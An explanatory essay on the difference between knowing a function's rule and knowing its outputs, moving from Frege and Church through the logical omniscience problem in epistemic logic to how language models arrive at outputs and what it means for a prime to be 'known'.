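# Do language models know a function, or only its outputs? Knowledge of computations that have not been run

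## What is the difference between knowing a function and knowing its outputs?

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Someone can know a function as a rule, which is a procedure or definition for getting the output from the input, or as a table, which is the set of its input-output pairs. For doubling, the rule is "multiply by two" and the table pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on without end. The difference hardly matters here, because anyone who has the rule can fill in any row of the table on demand. It matters a great deal for other functions, such as the one that takes a position and returns the decimal digit of pi at that position. A student can learn a correct method for finding these digits in an afternoon and still not know the millionth one. It is also possible to know some of the digits without any method, as a child does after memorizing 3.14159 from a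 classroom poster.

The millionth digit is the result of a computation the student has not run, although the rule and the input already determine it. Philosophers ask what it takes to know such a result, or to hold a reasonable opinion about it. The same distinction now arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give correct outputs for many functions, and can produce a correct output by applying a rule, recalling a memorised row of a table, or combining the two. The difference shows when someone asks about an input that is new to the model.

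### Rules and tables

The meaning of "function" in mathematics has changed over time. Paul Taylor, in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, traces the older, rule-like notion to Leonhard Euler, who in 1748 took a function to be an expression formed from arithmetical operations and others such as the logarithm. In 1829, Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed the table-like notion, in which any set of input-output pairs is a function so long as each input has a single output. Mathematicians thought this far too general to be useful until 1870, but twentieth-century students learned it as the definition. It covers functions for which nobody has a formula, but, as Taylor points out, you can't tell two algorithms for the same function apart by their input-output pairs.

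The German logician Gottlob Frege kept both notions and related them in *Function and Concept*, a lecture of January 1891. He said that expressions such as 2·1³ + 1, 2·4³ + 4 and 2·5³ + 5 share the pattern 2·( )³ + ( ), which is incomplete because it has gaps for an input. He then compared x² − 4x with x(x − 4). When x is 5, the first is 25 − 20 and the second is 5 · 1, so both give 5. They give the same output for every other input too, so their graphs are the same curve. Frege said they have the same "value-range", his term for the set of pairings of inputs with outputs.

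The same lecture introduced Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "2⁴" and "4·4" both refer to 16, but they differ in sense, which is roughly the way an expression presents the thing it names. Frege's evidence was that a person can accept one sentence and doubt another that differs only in using a different name for the same thing. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know they are the same may believe something of one and deny it of the other.

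Fifty years later the American logician Alonzo Church (1941), in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, turned this into a choice about when two functions are the same. He defined a function as a "rule of correspondence" that yields a value for any argument to which it applies. If two functions count as the same whenever they accept the same inputs and give the same output for each, Church calls them functions in extension. If they can count as different because their rules differ in meaning, even though their results always agree, he calls them functions in intension.

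One way to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n is to start at 0 and run a loop that adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. Another is to use the formula n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4, the loop gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and the formula gives 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. For n = 1,000,000, the loop takes a million additions, while the formula takes an addition, a multiplication and a halving; both give 500,000,500,000. It is easy to prove that they always agree. If the formula is right for n, adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula for n + 1. The loop and the formula are therefore one function in extension but two in intension. Someone could use the loop for years without suspecting that the formula exists, and no record of correct outputs, however long, would reveal which of the two had produced them.

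Church declined to say how much two rules must differ to count as distinct. He held that there are many notions of function in intension, and he applied the name to any standard of sameness stricter than agreement in outputs. His own notation, the lambda calculus, can write "add one to x" as either λx[x + 1] or λx[(x + 2) − 1]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Lambda Calculus* notes that nothing in the basic calculus proves that these two expressions denote the same function. A logician who wants them to coincide can add a law. The encyclopedia's companion article, *The λ-Calculus and Type Theory*, describes one such law, eta-contraction, under which computable functions with the same table of inputs and outputs no longer count as distinct.

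In *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, Yiannis Moschovakis models the sense of an expression as an algorithm and its reference as the value that the algorithm yields. He distinguishes the algorithm from the program, which is only a piece of text. The summing loop is the same algorithm when written in two programming languages, whereas the loop and the formula are different algorithms that share a table of inputs and outputs. On this account, a person can fully understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true. His example is "there exist infinitely many twin primes" (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), a famous open problem when he wrote. Understanding it means grasping the procedure that would settle it, even if that procedure has infinitely many steps and nobody could carry it out.

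The words "intension" and "extension" are ambiguous in a way that "rule" and "table" are not. Rudolf Carnap settled on them for a broader contrast between what a term means and what it denotes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* recounts. Philosophers of language often define an intension by what a term picks out in each possible world, that is, each way things might have been. Arithmetic is the same in all possible worlds, so by that definition λx[x + 1] and λx[(x + 2) − 1] have the same intension, whereas the logicians say their intensions differ. A theory of knowledge built on possible worlds also fails to distinguish the two, and it credits people with knowing every logical consequence of what they know (the problem of logical omniscience).

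### What a person can have and lack

Two functions illustrate the possible states of knowledge. One gives the nth digit of pi after the decimal point, so the first output is 1, the second is 4 and the fifth is 9. The other gives the last digit of 7 to the power n. The first five powers are 7, 49, 343, 2401 and 16807, so the outputs are 7, 9, 3, 1 and 7. The outputs repeat every four steps, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating cycle, because pi is irrational.

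A student who has just read the definition "multiply n sevens together and keep the last digit" knows the rule but does not yet know any of its outputs. She could work out the output for any small n.

The child with the poster knows five decimal digits of pi as well as anyone does, but he has no rule and cannot produce a sixth. He could not deduce it from the five either, because a finite list of outputs never determines the rest. For example, the numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 fit n(n + 1)/2, which gives 21 next, but they also fit n(n + 1)/2 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5), which gives 141. People who find 21 obvious are relying on a preference for simple rules, which is usually a good one but does not come from the five numbers.

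People who have learned some arithmetic usually have both kinds of knowledge. They know the times tables by heart and use long multiplication for everything else. Having both always means knowing the rule and only some of its outputs, because the rule covers infinitely many cases and people memorise only a few.

Someone can also have a rule without knowing which function it computes. Suppose a clerk is told to divide n by 4 and write 7 if the remainder is 1, 9 if it is 2, 3 if it is 3, and 1 if it is 0. He will give the last digit of 7 to the power n correctly every time, though he may not know that powers of 7 are involved. For n = 1,000,000, the remainder is 0, so he writes 1. The student who multiplies everything out gets the same digit at the end of a number 845,099 digits long. She knows what the digit is the last digit of, but she doesn't have his shortcut. Neither of them knows that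 the two rules give the same output for every n until somebody shows them why the last digits repeat.

### Naming a digit without knowing which digit it is

"The millionth digit of pi" picks out exactly one digit. A person who understands pi and can count understands the phrase completely and can use it to say true things, such as that the millionth digit of pi is less than ten. But if someone asks her which digit it is, she has to answer with a numeral, such as "3" or "8", rather than repeat the phrase.

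*Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels, 2022) discusses what makes an answer of this kind final. Philosophers call knowledge about the number itself *de re*, as opposed to knowledge that some description is true. The paper starts from Saul Kripke's view that computing a function is best seen as a way of coming to know *which* number its value is. Kripke called a term a "buck-stopper" for a person if, once she has heard it, it makes no sense for her to go on asking "how much is that?". For most people who learned decimal notation at school, "24" is a buck-stopper. A row of twenty-four strokes names the same number but is not a buck-stopper, because a reader would have to count the strokes.

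A standard numeral is a way of writing a number that shows which number it is, such as "7". What qualifies depends partly on the reader and on the size of the number. Shapiro and colleagues point out that when Avogadro's number is written out as 602214090000000000000000, it still seems fair to ask what number that is, though scientific notation helps. Perhaps no notation helps a human reader with the product of two sixty-digit primes, the kind of number that computers exchange to secure a transaction, because all 119 or 120 digits are needed to identify it. Theories of computation avoid such limits by assuming a calculator with unlimited time and attention. The problem does not arise for a single decimal digit, because ten familiar numerals cover every case.

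An answer should be given as a standard numeral because other notations can hide the work of computing it. Shapiro and colleagues describe a notation that does this. In their example, no procedure can decide which numbers belong to a certain set, and the notation gives even numerals to the members and odd numerals to all other numbers. Given a number's numeral, deciding whether the number belongs to the set only requires checking whether the numeral is even, but no procedure can tell which number a given numeral stands for. Shapiro therefore accepts a notation only if some procedure leads from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next one. Ordinary decimal notation meets this condition, while the notation in the example does not. Naming a digit "the millionth digit of pi" is a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves all the calculating to the reader.

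### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model is a neural network that produces text. The network consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. For text, the task is typically to predict what comes next. Post-training then refines the result, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Engineers don't type in a rule for powers of seven at any stage, so if the finished model has one, training put it into the weights.

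Models handle text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Each pass can perform only a limited number of steps one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on that number for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting an operation such as adding two numbers as one step. For the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the limit is 11,662 steps at the maximum text length. Doubling the length adds only 20. A pass therefore can't multiply by seven a million times in sequence, but it might be able to apply the clerk's remainder rule, which needs only the last two digits of n.

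A lookup table of every input and its output can stand in for any function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to deal with this possibility in their definition of depth, because the number of sequential steps such a table needs depends only on the size of the input, however long the function's own rule would take to run. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the input. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick two ten-digit numbers to add, which is about three billion for every weight in the largest Gemma 3 model. A model could memorise a few of those sums, but its weights could not store them all one by one.

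Longer calculations have to spread over several passes. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and these become input to later passes. Even a short answer involves some of this if it has several tokens, because each token takes its own pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore approximates single-pass computation with a tight cap on output, such as 32 tokens for multiple-choice questions, which leaves little room for intermediate steps. Many current systems also have tools that run a program the model writes and return the result as text.

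A model can thus arrive at a correct output in four ways, and "not computed" means something different in each.

| Way of arriving at the output | Where the work happens | What "not computed" means |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Somewhere else, before training, when a person or machine worked out the value that went into the training text | The model has carried out no step of the rule, even if its answer is correct |
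| Computation within a forward pass | In the layers of the network, out of the reader's sight | The pass does not carry out the steps that lead to the output, perhaps because they are too many |
| Written steps | Over many passes, with intermediate results in the text | The written work has not yet reached the result |
| Running code | On a computer outside the network | The program may exist, but nothing has executed it |

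A model that gives 1 as the last digit of 7 to the power 1,000,000 may have seen the question in training. Or it may have applied the remainder rule within a single forward pass, written out that 1,000,000 is a multiple of four and drawn the conclusion, or run a one-line program. If it shows no working and used no tool, a reader cannot tell from the digit whether the model recalled it or computed it internally. For the millionth digit of pi, recall is conceivable because long lists of pi's digits are public, and code could easily compute it. A model is unlikely to calculate it in a single forward pass, because finding the nth digit takes more computation as n grows.

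A model can also be right by luck. A forward pass produces a token whether or not the network has worked out the answer, so a model can always print some digit. A blind guess at a digit of pi is right about one time in ten. The last digit of a power of seven is always 7, 9, 3 or 1, so a guesser who has noticed this is right about one time in four.

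## Why does the standard theory of knowledge say that whoever knows the rule knows every output?

Suppose a short program starts with the number 2. At every step it squares the current number, adds 1 and keeps only the last two digits. Let f(n) be the number it has reached after n steps. Then f(1) is 5, f(2) is 26 and f(3) is 77, because 26² + 1 = 677. Maya, a programmer, has read the program and understands every instruction, but she has never run it for a million steps, so in the ordinary sense of "know" she does not know that f(1,000,000) is 30. The standard formal theory of knowledge, which dates from 1962, implies that Maya knows this output and all the others, and that someone who has never seen the program knows them too.

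### Knowledge as truth in every open world

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the standard theory in his book *Knowledge and Belief*. On this theory, a person's information rules out some possible worlds and leaves the rest open, and the person knows a statement if it is true in every open world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she is left with two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog because only one of them does. She could find out by looking over the fence, which would rule out one of the two worlds.

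Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", where φ stands for any statement. Two principles follow from Hintikka's definition, as Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, set out:

- Closure under implication: if an agent knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then the agent knows ψ. The reason is that φ is true in every open world, and so is the implication, which makes ψ true there as well.
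- Knowledge generalization: every agent knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all worlds and therefore in all the open ones.

An agent that satisfies both principles is logically omniscient. Each principle seems reasonable enough on its own. For example, someone who knows that it is raining, and that the road is wet whenever it rains, can surely work out that the road is wet.

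### From the program to all of its outputs

Let D be the definition of Maya's program, together with the ordinary rules of arithmetic. It says that f(0) is 2 and that, for every k, f(k + 1) is the last two digits of f(k)² + 1. Anyone who accepts D can write down the following lines:

1. f(1) = 2² + 1 = 5.
2. f(2) = 5² + 1 = 26.
3. f(3) = 77, the last two digits of 26² + 1 = 677.
4. f(4) = 30, the last two digits of 77² + 1 = 5930.

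These lines prove that D implies f(4) = 30, so "if D, then f(4) = 30" is a logical truth. Maya knows this conditional by knowledge generalization. She also knows D, because she has read the program, so she knows by closure that f(4) = 30.

The same argument applies to f(1,000,000). The proof has a million lines, but neither principle depends on the length of a proof. The argument also applies to any other program and any input on which it stops, because a record of the run is a proof of the output from the definition. On Hintikka's theory, whoever knows the rule for a computable function therefore knows every output.

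It is hard to say where the argument goes wrong, because Maya would accept any single line of the proof if someone showed it to her. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, suggest that the problem arises because theorists want rational agents to be capable of simple inferences, and nearly every long inference consists of simple ones.

The problem also has a stronger form, which doesn't require the person to know the definition of f. Once we fix what f stands for, "f(1,000,000) = 30" means that applying a certain operation a million times, starting from 2, gives 30. Arithmetic is the same in all possible worlds, so this is true in every world that is open to anyone. By Hintikka's definition, a person who has never heard of the program therefore knows its millionth value, and a child who memorised five decimals of pi from a poster also knows the millionth. Nobody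 could ever learn an output on this account, because the output was never different in any open world. Giving up closure would not help, since this version of the argument doesn't use it.

### Stalnaker on why the idealisation is hard to drop

In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker doubted that omniscience could be defended as a simplification of the kind physicists make when they calculate with frictionless surfaces and add friction later. Computing makes no sense for an agent who already knows all the consequences of its information. Maya would have no reason to run her program, or to write it in the first place. Stalnaker thought computation was too central to thinking for a theory of knowledge to treat leaving it out as harmless.

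But he did not think logicians could just delete the assumption either, because Hintikka's theory contains no separate assumption to delete. It treats what a person knows as a set of possible worlds. "f(4) = 30" and "f(1,000,000) = 30" are both true in every possible world, so the theory cannot describe someone who knows one but not the other. Describing such a person requires a different account of knowledge.

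One candidate is that people know the sentences they have stored in their heads. Stalnaker objected that storage is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge. A person may have stored a telephone number that she can't recall when she needs it. She also knows many things that she has never put into words, such as that 1,000,003 is greater than 12. Whether she knows something depends on whether the information is available to guide what she says and does, which varies with the task. Stalnaker complained that nobody had a good account of availability to replace the idealisation.

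He also tried to explain some cases of apparent ignorance without giving up possible worlds. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone who says "I don't know if a dodecahedron has 12 faces" because he doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means. What he doesn't know is the meaning of a word, which varies from world to world. This explanation doesn't apply to Maya, because she understands all the terms in her program.

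Schwarz calls cases like Maya's the hard ones. His example is a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake afterwards by listing the replies one at a time, without telling him anything he didn't already know. Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed that a mind stores information in separate fragments, so a person can have all the facts without having put them together. Schwarz considers this promising but too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, then fail with seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of do not explain why. Maya's case fits his objection, since she could easily combine the first few steps of her program.

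Another response is to keep the theory and change what K means. According to stevewatson.info's *Epistemic Logic*, a set of lecture notes, Hintikka found the results much less odd if K stands for what a person could come to know. Logicians now often call this implicit knowledge. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), say this notion works well for analysing networks of computers. The designer ascribes knowledge to each machine from outside, without assuming that the machine computes what it knows or can answer questions about it. But a machine can act only on what it knows explicitly. Likewise, if Maya has to type f(1,000,000) into a form, it doesn't help her that the answer follows from what she has read.

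### Four repairs

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of changing the theory so that agents need not be omniscient. Each allows a model in which Maya knows the definition D but does not know that f(1,000,000) = 30. The four approaches differ in how fully they explain why she doesn't know it.

The simplest repair is to represent an agent's knowledge as a list of sentences that the theorist writes down. Maya's list contains D but not "f(1,000,000) = 30". That describes her correctly, but the only explanation for the missing sentence is that the theorist didn't write it down. A list can also contain "A and B" without A, or both A and its denial. And because the theorist must decide what Maya knows before building the model, we can't learn what she knows from the model. The computer scientist Kurt Konolige improved on this by generating the list from starting sentences and a fixed set of inference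 rules, which don't have to produce every consequence. If the rules produce D but not the millionth value, they explain why Maya knows the program but not the output.

The second repair adds a condition to Hintikka's definition, so that an agent knows a statement if it is true in all the open worlds and the agent is aware of it. This makes sense for someone who lacks a concept. A person who has never heard of the program isn't aware of any statement about f and so knows none of its outputs, which solves the stronger form of the problem. Maya's case is harder. Economists usually assume that people are aware of every statement built from notions they have, and she has the notions of the program, of a million and of 30. By that standard she is aware of "f(1,000,000) = 30" and therefore knows it. To get the right result, the theorist has to stipulate that she isn't aware of this one statement,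 for a reason that lies outside the model.

In the awareness model, Maya might also wonder about a possibility that no open world matches. She might wonder whether the output is 47, but it is 30 in every open world. Halpern and Pucella describe a similar case, in which a person doesn't know whether a large number n is prime. When n is in fact prime, an awareness model can represent her with a single world, in which n is prime and she is unaware of it. The model represents the situation as an outsider who knows the answer would see it.

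Theorists added impossible worlds to handle this case better. These worlds break the laws of logic or arithmetic, but the agent can treat them as open possibilities. Maya could have a hundred worlds, one for each output from 0 to 99, and 99 of them would be impossible. She doesn't know the output because it differs across her worlds, just as Zoe's worlds differ about the dog.

Halpern and Pucella add a way of choosing these worlds. The theorist starts with a generous set and uses a simple test to remove the clearly impossible ones. In their example, such a test could establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. Maya might notice that no square ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8, so a square plus one never ends in 3, 4, 8 or 9. That removes forty of her hundred worlds, but 47 remains a candidate. With more computation she can remove more worlds, so the model shows how thinking can be informative.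 The theorist still has to choose the initial set and the test.

It is also unclear what an impossible world would be like in detail. If the program gives 47 after a million steps in such a world, some step must have gone wrong, and Maya would reject the faulty line if she saw it. Halpern and Pucella avoid this problem by leaving the details of multiplication out of their description. Schwarz raises the same difficulty about his chess blunder. He asks what the impossible situation was like in which his move was safe, and whether the opponent's bishop was unable to move. He finds no answer plausible, and thinks that adding impossible worlds misdescribes a failure to use information as a lack of information.

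### Algorithmic knowledge

The remaining repair replaces the list with a procedure. Halpern and colleagues divide an agent's state into an algorithm and its data. Given a statement, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the answer is "Yes". "No" means the agent does not know the statement, which is different from knowing that the statement is false. "?" means the agent cannot work out whether it knows the statement.

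Suppose Maya's algorithm for checking a claim about f runs the program for at most a thousand steps. It returns "Yes" if the program produces the claimed value, "No" if the program produces a different one, and "?" if the program needs more than a thousand steps. It therefore returns "Yes" for "f(4) = 30", "No" for "f(4) = 31", and "?" for "f(1,000,000) = 30". A colleague with the same definition has noticed that f(5) is 1 and f(6) is 2, so the program is back at its starting number after six steps and will repeat the same six values forever. His algorithm divides n by 6 and looks up the value for the remainder. Since 1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 4, and f(4) = 30, his algorithm returns "Yes" for "f(1,000,000) = 30".

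Maya and her colleague have the same data but different algorithms. Halpern and colleagues use the division between data and algorithms to separate knowing that something is so from knowing how to work something out. Their own example compares two blackjack players. A beginner applies a simple rule to the cards on the table, while an expert also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and applies a better rule. The division is not always clear, since a secret key for decoding messages could count as data or as part of the decoding algorithm.

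The existence of a suitable algorithm isn't enough for knowledge. An algorithm that always answers "Yes" is right about "f(1,000,000) = 30", and Maya could easily carry it out, but she would not know the output unless she also knew that this was the right algorithm for that claim. Halpern and colleagues therefore count only the algorithm in the agent's state at the time. They call an algorithm sound if it says "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the statement, and "No" only when the agent lacks it. Without soundness, the definition describes belief, because an algorithm can answer "Yes" to something false. But a sound algorithm may still give the agent no knowledge, since one that answers "?" to everything is sound.

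Of the four repairs, this one comes closest to explaining Maya's ignorance, because her ignorance follows from what her algorithm does on a long input. But the limit of a thousand steps is arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues assume that an algorithm finishes within one round, and the theorist decides how much work fits into a round. If the round is long enough, Maya knows the millionth value. Halpern and Pucella add that a person who doesn't know whether a number is prime may not be using an algorithm that is easy to describe. The theorist then has to pick one, and "she knows that n is prime" means that n has passed that particular test.

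### What the four repairs can express

Despite these differences, the four repairs can describe the same states of knowledge if the theorist allows an agent that considers no genuine world possible. For any finite set of sentences, each repair then has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, whatever consistent facts hold in the world. The set could contain D and "f(1,000,000) = 47", or "A and B" without A. This result comes from earlier work that Halpern and Pucella build on.

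The proof for awareness models uses a model in which no world is open. Every statement is then true in all the open worlds, because there is no counterexample, so the awareness condition alone determines what the agent knows. The proof for impossible worlds uses a single open world, an impossible one in which exactly the chosen sentences are true. It follows that none of the four repairs imposes any law of knowledge, including closure and the others that made the agent look rational.

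The repairs differ once the agent must consider at least one genuine world possible. In awareness models and impossible-worlds models, the agent then can't know both A and its denial, because no genuine world makes both true. Models that define knowledge by a list or an algorithm still allow the agent to know both, because they don't define knowledge in terms of worlds.

Awareness models and models with impossible worlds differ more once probabilities are added, because Maya can be uncertain about an output only if the model leaves more than one output possible. In an awareness model, two logically equivalent statements always have the same probability. If every world respects arithmetic, "f(1,000,000) = 30" has probability 1, even when Maya isn't aware of it. A model with impossible worlds can give each of her hundred candidate outputs a probability of 1/100. But it requires only that a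 statement's probability lie between 0 and 1, so the probabilities of a statement and its denial may add up to more or less than 1. The model can represent Maya's uncertainty about a result she hasn't computed, but it doesn't determine which probabilities would be reasonable.

### Measuring the work in an inference

Artemov and Kuznets object that all these repairs either allow a piece of knowledge or block it, and that a filter strong enough to stop omniscience usually stops ordinary reasoning too. They compare noughts and crosses with chess. In principle, the rules of either game determine how to avoid losing. Many adults have worked this out for noughts and crosses, but nobody has for chess. An omniscient agent would play both games perfectly, and an agent without closure might play neither, so the difference between the games disappears in both cases. Artemov and Kuznets accept that limits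 on an algorithm's running time could restore the difference, but these limits would lie outside the logic.

Some logicians have therefore included the steps of reasoning in the theory. In the step logics of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, an agent draws conclusions over time and knows only what it has derived so far. If each line of Maya's calculation counts as one inference and she makes one inference per step, she knows f(4) after four steps and f(1,000,000) after a million. Ho Ngoc Duc used a series of knowledge operators Kⁿ, where Kⁿφ means that n steps of reasoning are enough to reach φ. K⁰ covers what the agent already knows, and another operator covers everything it could eventually reach. Artemov and Kuznets note that even "reachable in n steps" describes only what an agent could know, because the agent might choose a bad strategy or do nothing. They also found no convenient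 semantics for Duc's system.

They propose comparing the length of a claim to knowledge with the length of a proof. A theory passes their weak test if, for every valid statement A that an agent knows F, F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of A, such as its square or cube. It passes the strong test if a computer can also construct that proof from A in a number of steps limited by a fixed polynomial in the length of A.

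Standard logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both tests. In such a logic, "the agent knows F" is one symbol longer than F, however hard F is to prove. If the logic passed the weak test, every logical truth would have a proof not much longer than itself. Artemov and Kuznets show that this would make two classes of problems, NP and co-NP, the same. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP contains those for which a "no" has one. If the logic passed the strong test, P would equal NP, and a computer could quickly answer every question in NP. Most computer scientists expect that NP differs from both co-NP and P.

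Maya's program shows the mismatch on a small scale. Multiplying n by ten adds one digit to the claim that she knows f(n), while the line-by-line calculation becomes ten times as long. (Her colleague's shortcut avoids this, but not every program has one.)

Justification logics include the evidence in the claim. Instead of Kφ, they use t:φ, which means that t is evidence for φ. Buss and Kuznets (2011) give the axiom that replaces closure, s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G). If s is evidence that F implies G, and t is evidence for F, then the combination s·t is evidence for G. Maya's evidence for f(4) = 30 combines her evidence for four steps. By the direct route, her evidence for the millionth value would have a million parts, so the claim to know it would be as long as the computation behind it. Artemov and Kuznets had earlier shown that logics of this kind pass a proof-length test.

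The tests can show whether a theory of knowledge ignores how much reasoning a claim requires, but not whether a million steps are too many for a particular person such as Maya. A polynomial limit restricts how fast proofs grow as claims get longer, so it doesn't apply to a single claim such as "f(1,000,000) = 30".

Other logics limit a different kind of depth, which is how many levels of "knows that" a statement contains. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023), "Ann knows that Ben knows that it is raining" has depth 2. Each agent also has a depth, and can know a statement only if the agent's depth is at least as great as the statement's. This is useful for puzzles about what people can infer from one another's silence, such as the one in which several children must each work out whether their own forehead is muddy by watching the others. Arthaud and Rinard prove that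 with k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve it. But "f(1,000,000) = 30" contains no "knows that", so its depth is 0, and even an agent of depth 0 knows every output of every program.

### Recent work on ignorance and cost

Some recent work starts from ignorance instead of knowledge. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts Stalnaker's example of William III of England. William was not ignorant of the fact that England could avoid war with France. But he reigned in the seventeenth century and had no concept of nuclear weapons, so he was ignorant of whether England could avoid a nuclear war with France. The statement "England could avoid war with France, and it either could or could not avoid a nuclear war" is logically equivalent to "England could avoid war with France", because the added clause is true either way. Yet William was ignorant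 of the longer statement, though not of the shorter one.

Their definition therefore depends on the topic of a statement as well as the worlds in which it is true. An agent is ignorant of whether φ holds if it doesn't grasp the topic of φ, or if φ is true in some of its open worlds and false in others. Someone who has never heard of Maya's program doesn't grasp the topic, so the definition correctly counts him as ignorant of the program's outputs. Maya does grasp the topic, and the output is 30 in all her open worlds, so the definition doesn't count her as ignorant of it. The account deals with the stronger form of the problem but not the original one.

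In *The problem of logical omniscience*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, Estrup (2025) argues that logic and the theory of knowledge cannot settle which consequences an agent can reach without drawing on the theory of computation, the study of language and the philosophy of mind. To address the original problem, Estrup's framework tracks how much computation an agent's inferences take as she carries out a task using a strategy she chooses. The amount of computation Maya needs to find f(1,000,000) would then depend on whether she works step by step or looks for a repeating pattern.

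There is still dispute about how general such a theory can be. Schwarz would like a model of how agents store and retrieve information, one that doesn't depend on the details of any particular mind. He is not sure one exists, because people fail to use what they know for many unrelated reasons, which may share no simple pattern.

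## Can knowing an output mean being able to work it out quickly enough?

On the algorithmic account of knowledge, whether Maya knows f(1,000,000) depends on how many steps her algorithm may take, and the theorist picks that number. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources that computations need, separates quick methods from slow ones less arbitrarily, by comparing how the number of steps grows as the questions get longer. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argued that people already rely on this distinction when they call a number "known", and that it explains some of the ways real thinkers fall short of logical omniscience.

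### A known prime and its unknown neighbour

When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, which has 12,978,189 digits. The meaning of "known" here is not obvious. It can't mean that somebody could print the digits. If a mathematician proved that 2^k − 1 was prime for some k so large that the Earth could not hold a printout, her colleagues would still call it a known prime.

Naming a new record prime takes more than an expression that picks out exactly one number and a proof that this number is prime. Otherwise anyone could break the record with the phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1", which picks out one number that is prime by definition. Nobody would accept this phrase as a new record, even though a program could find the number by testing the numbers after 2^43112609 − 1 one at a time. The program is sure to stop, because there is a prime between N and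 2N for every N greater than 1.

Aaronson attributes the difference to how fast we can turn each expression into digits. A known method takes k and produces the decimal digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. (In binary this is trivial, because 2^k − 1 is a row of k ones. For example, 31 is 2^5 − 1, or 11111.) For the next prime, no known method provably works at anything like this speed. So we can know a number without having its standard numeral, but only if we have a fast way of getting that numeral.

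A number can move from one group to the other. The first prime after 31 is 37, which is 31 + 6. If someone ran the long search and found that the next prime after the record was d larger, then "2^43112609 − 1 + d" would name a known prime, since adding d is quick.

The record for the largest known prime has changed since 2011. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project, announced that Luke Durant had found the prime 2^136279841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits (GIMPS, 2024). The same contrast holds between this number and the first prime after it.

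### Could a theorem remove the contrast?

Testing one number for primality is fast, meaning the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the number of digits. It is uncertain how many numbers the program would have to test. In 1936 Harald Cramér conjectured that the gap between a prime p and the next one is at most a constant times (log p)², where log p is the natural logarithm, about 2.3 times the number of digits. For the current record prime, (log p)² is roughly 9 × 10¹⁵. If Cramér was right, the search takes polynomial time. Aaronson accepts that a proof of the conjecture would turn "the first prime larger than 2^k − 1" into the name of a known prime.

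The conjecture is still open, but the numerical evidence favours it. *Weakening the Legendre Conjecture* (2026) reports that the gap stays below (log p)² for every prime from 11 up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) puts the largest observed gap at about 0.92 (log p)². The proven limits are far weaker. Cramér showed that gaps are at most a constant times √p log p if we assume the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes thin out among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, so this limit now holds without any assumption. It doesn't help much here, because √p has half as many digits as p. For the record prime, the theorem allows a gap whose length has more than 20 million digits.

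Other recent results do not settle the question. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) describes proofs by OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that some gaps between primes must be larger than mathematicians had shown. These lower limits grow only a little faster than log p, so they are compatible with Cramér's conjecture. *Cramér's Conjecture and Beurling's Conjecture Are Incompatible* (Pavlenkov, 2026) proves that at most one of the two conjectures is true, but does not determine which, if either, is.

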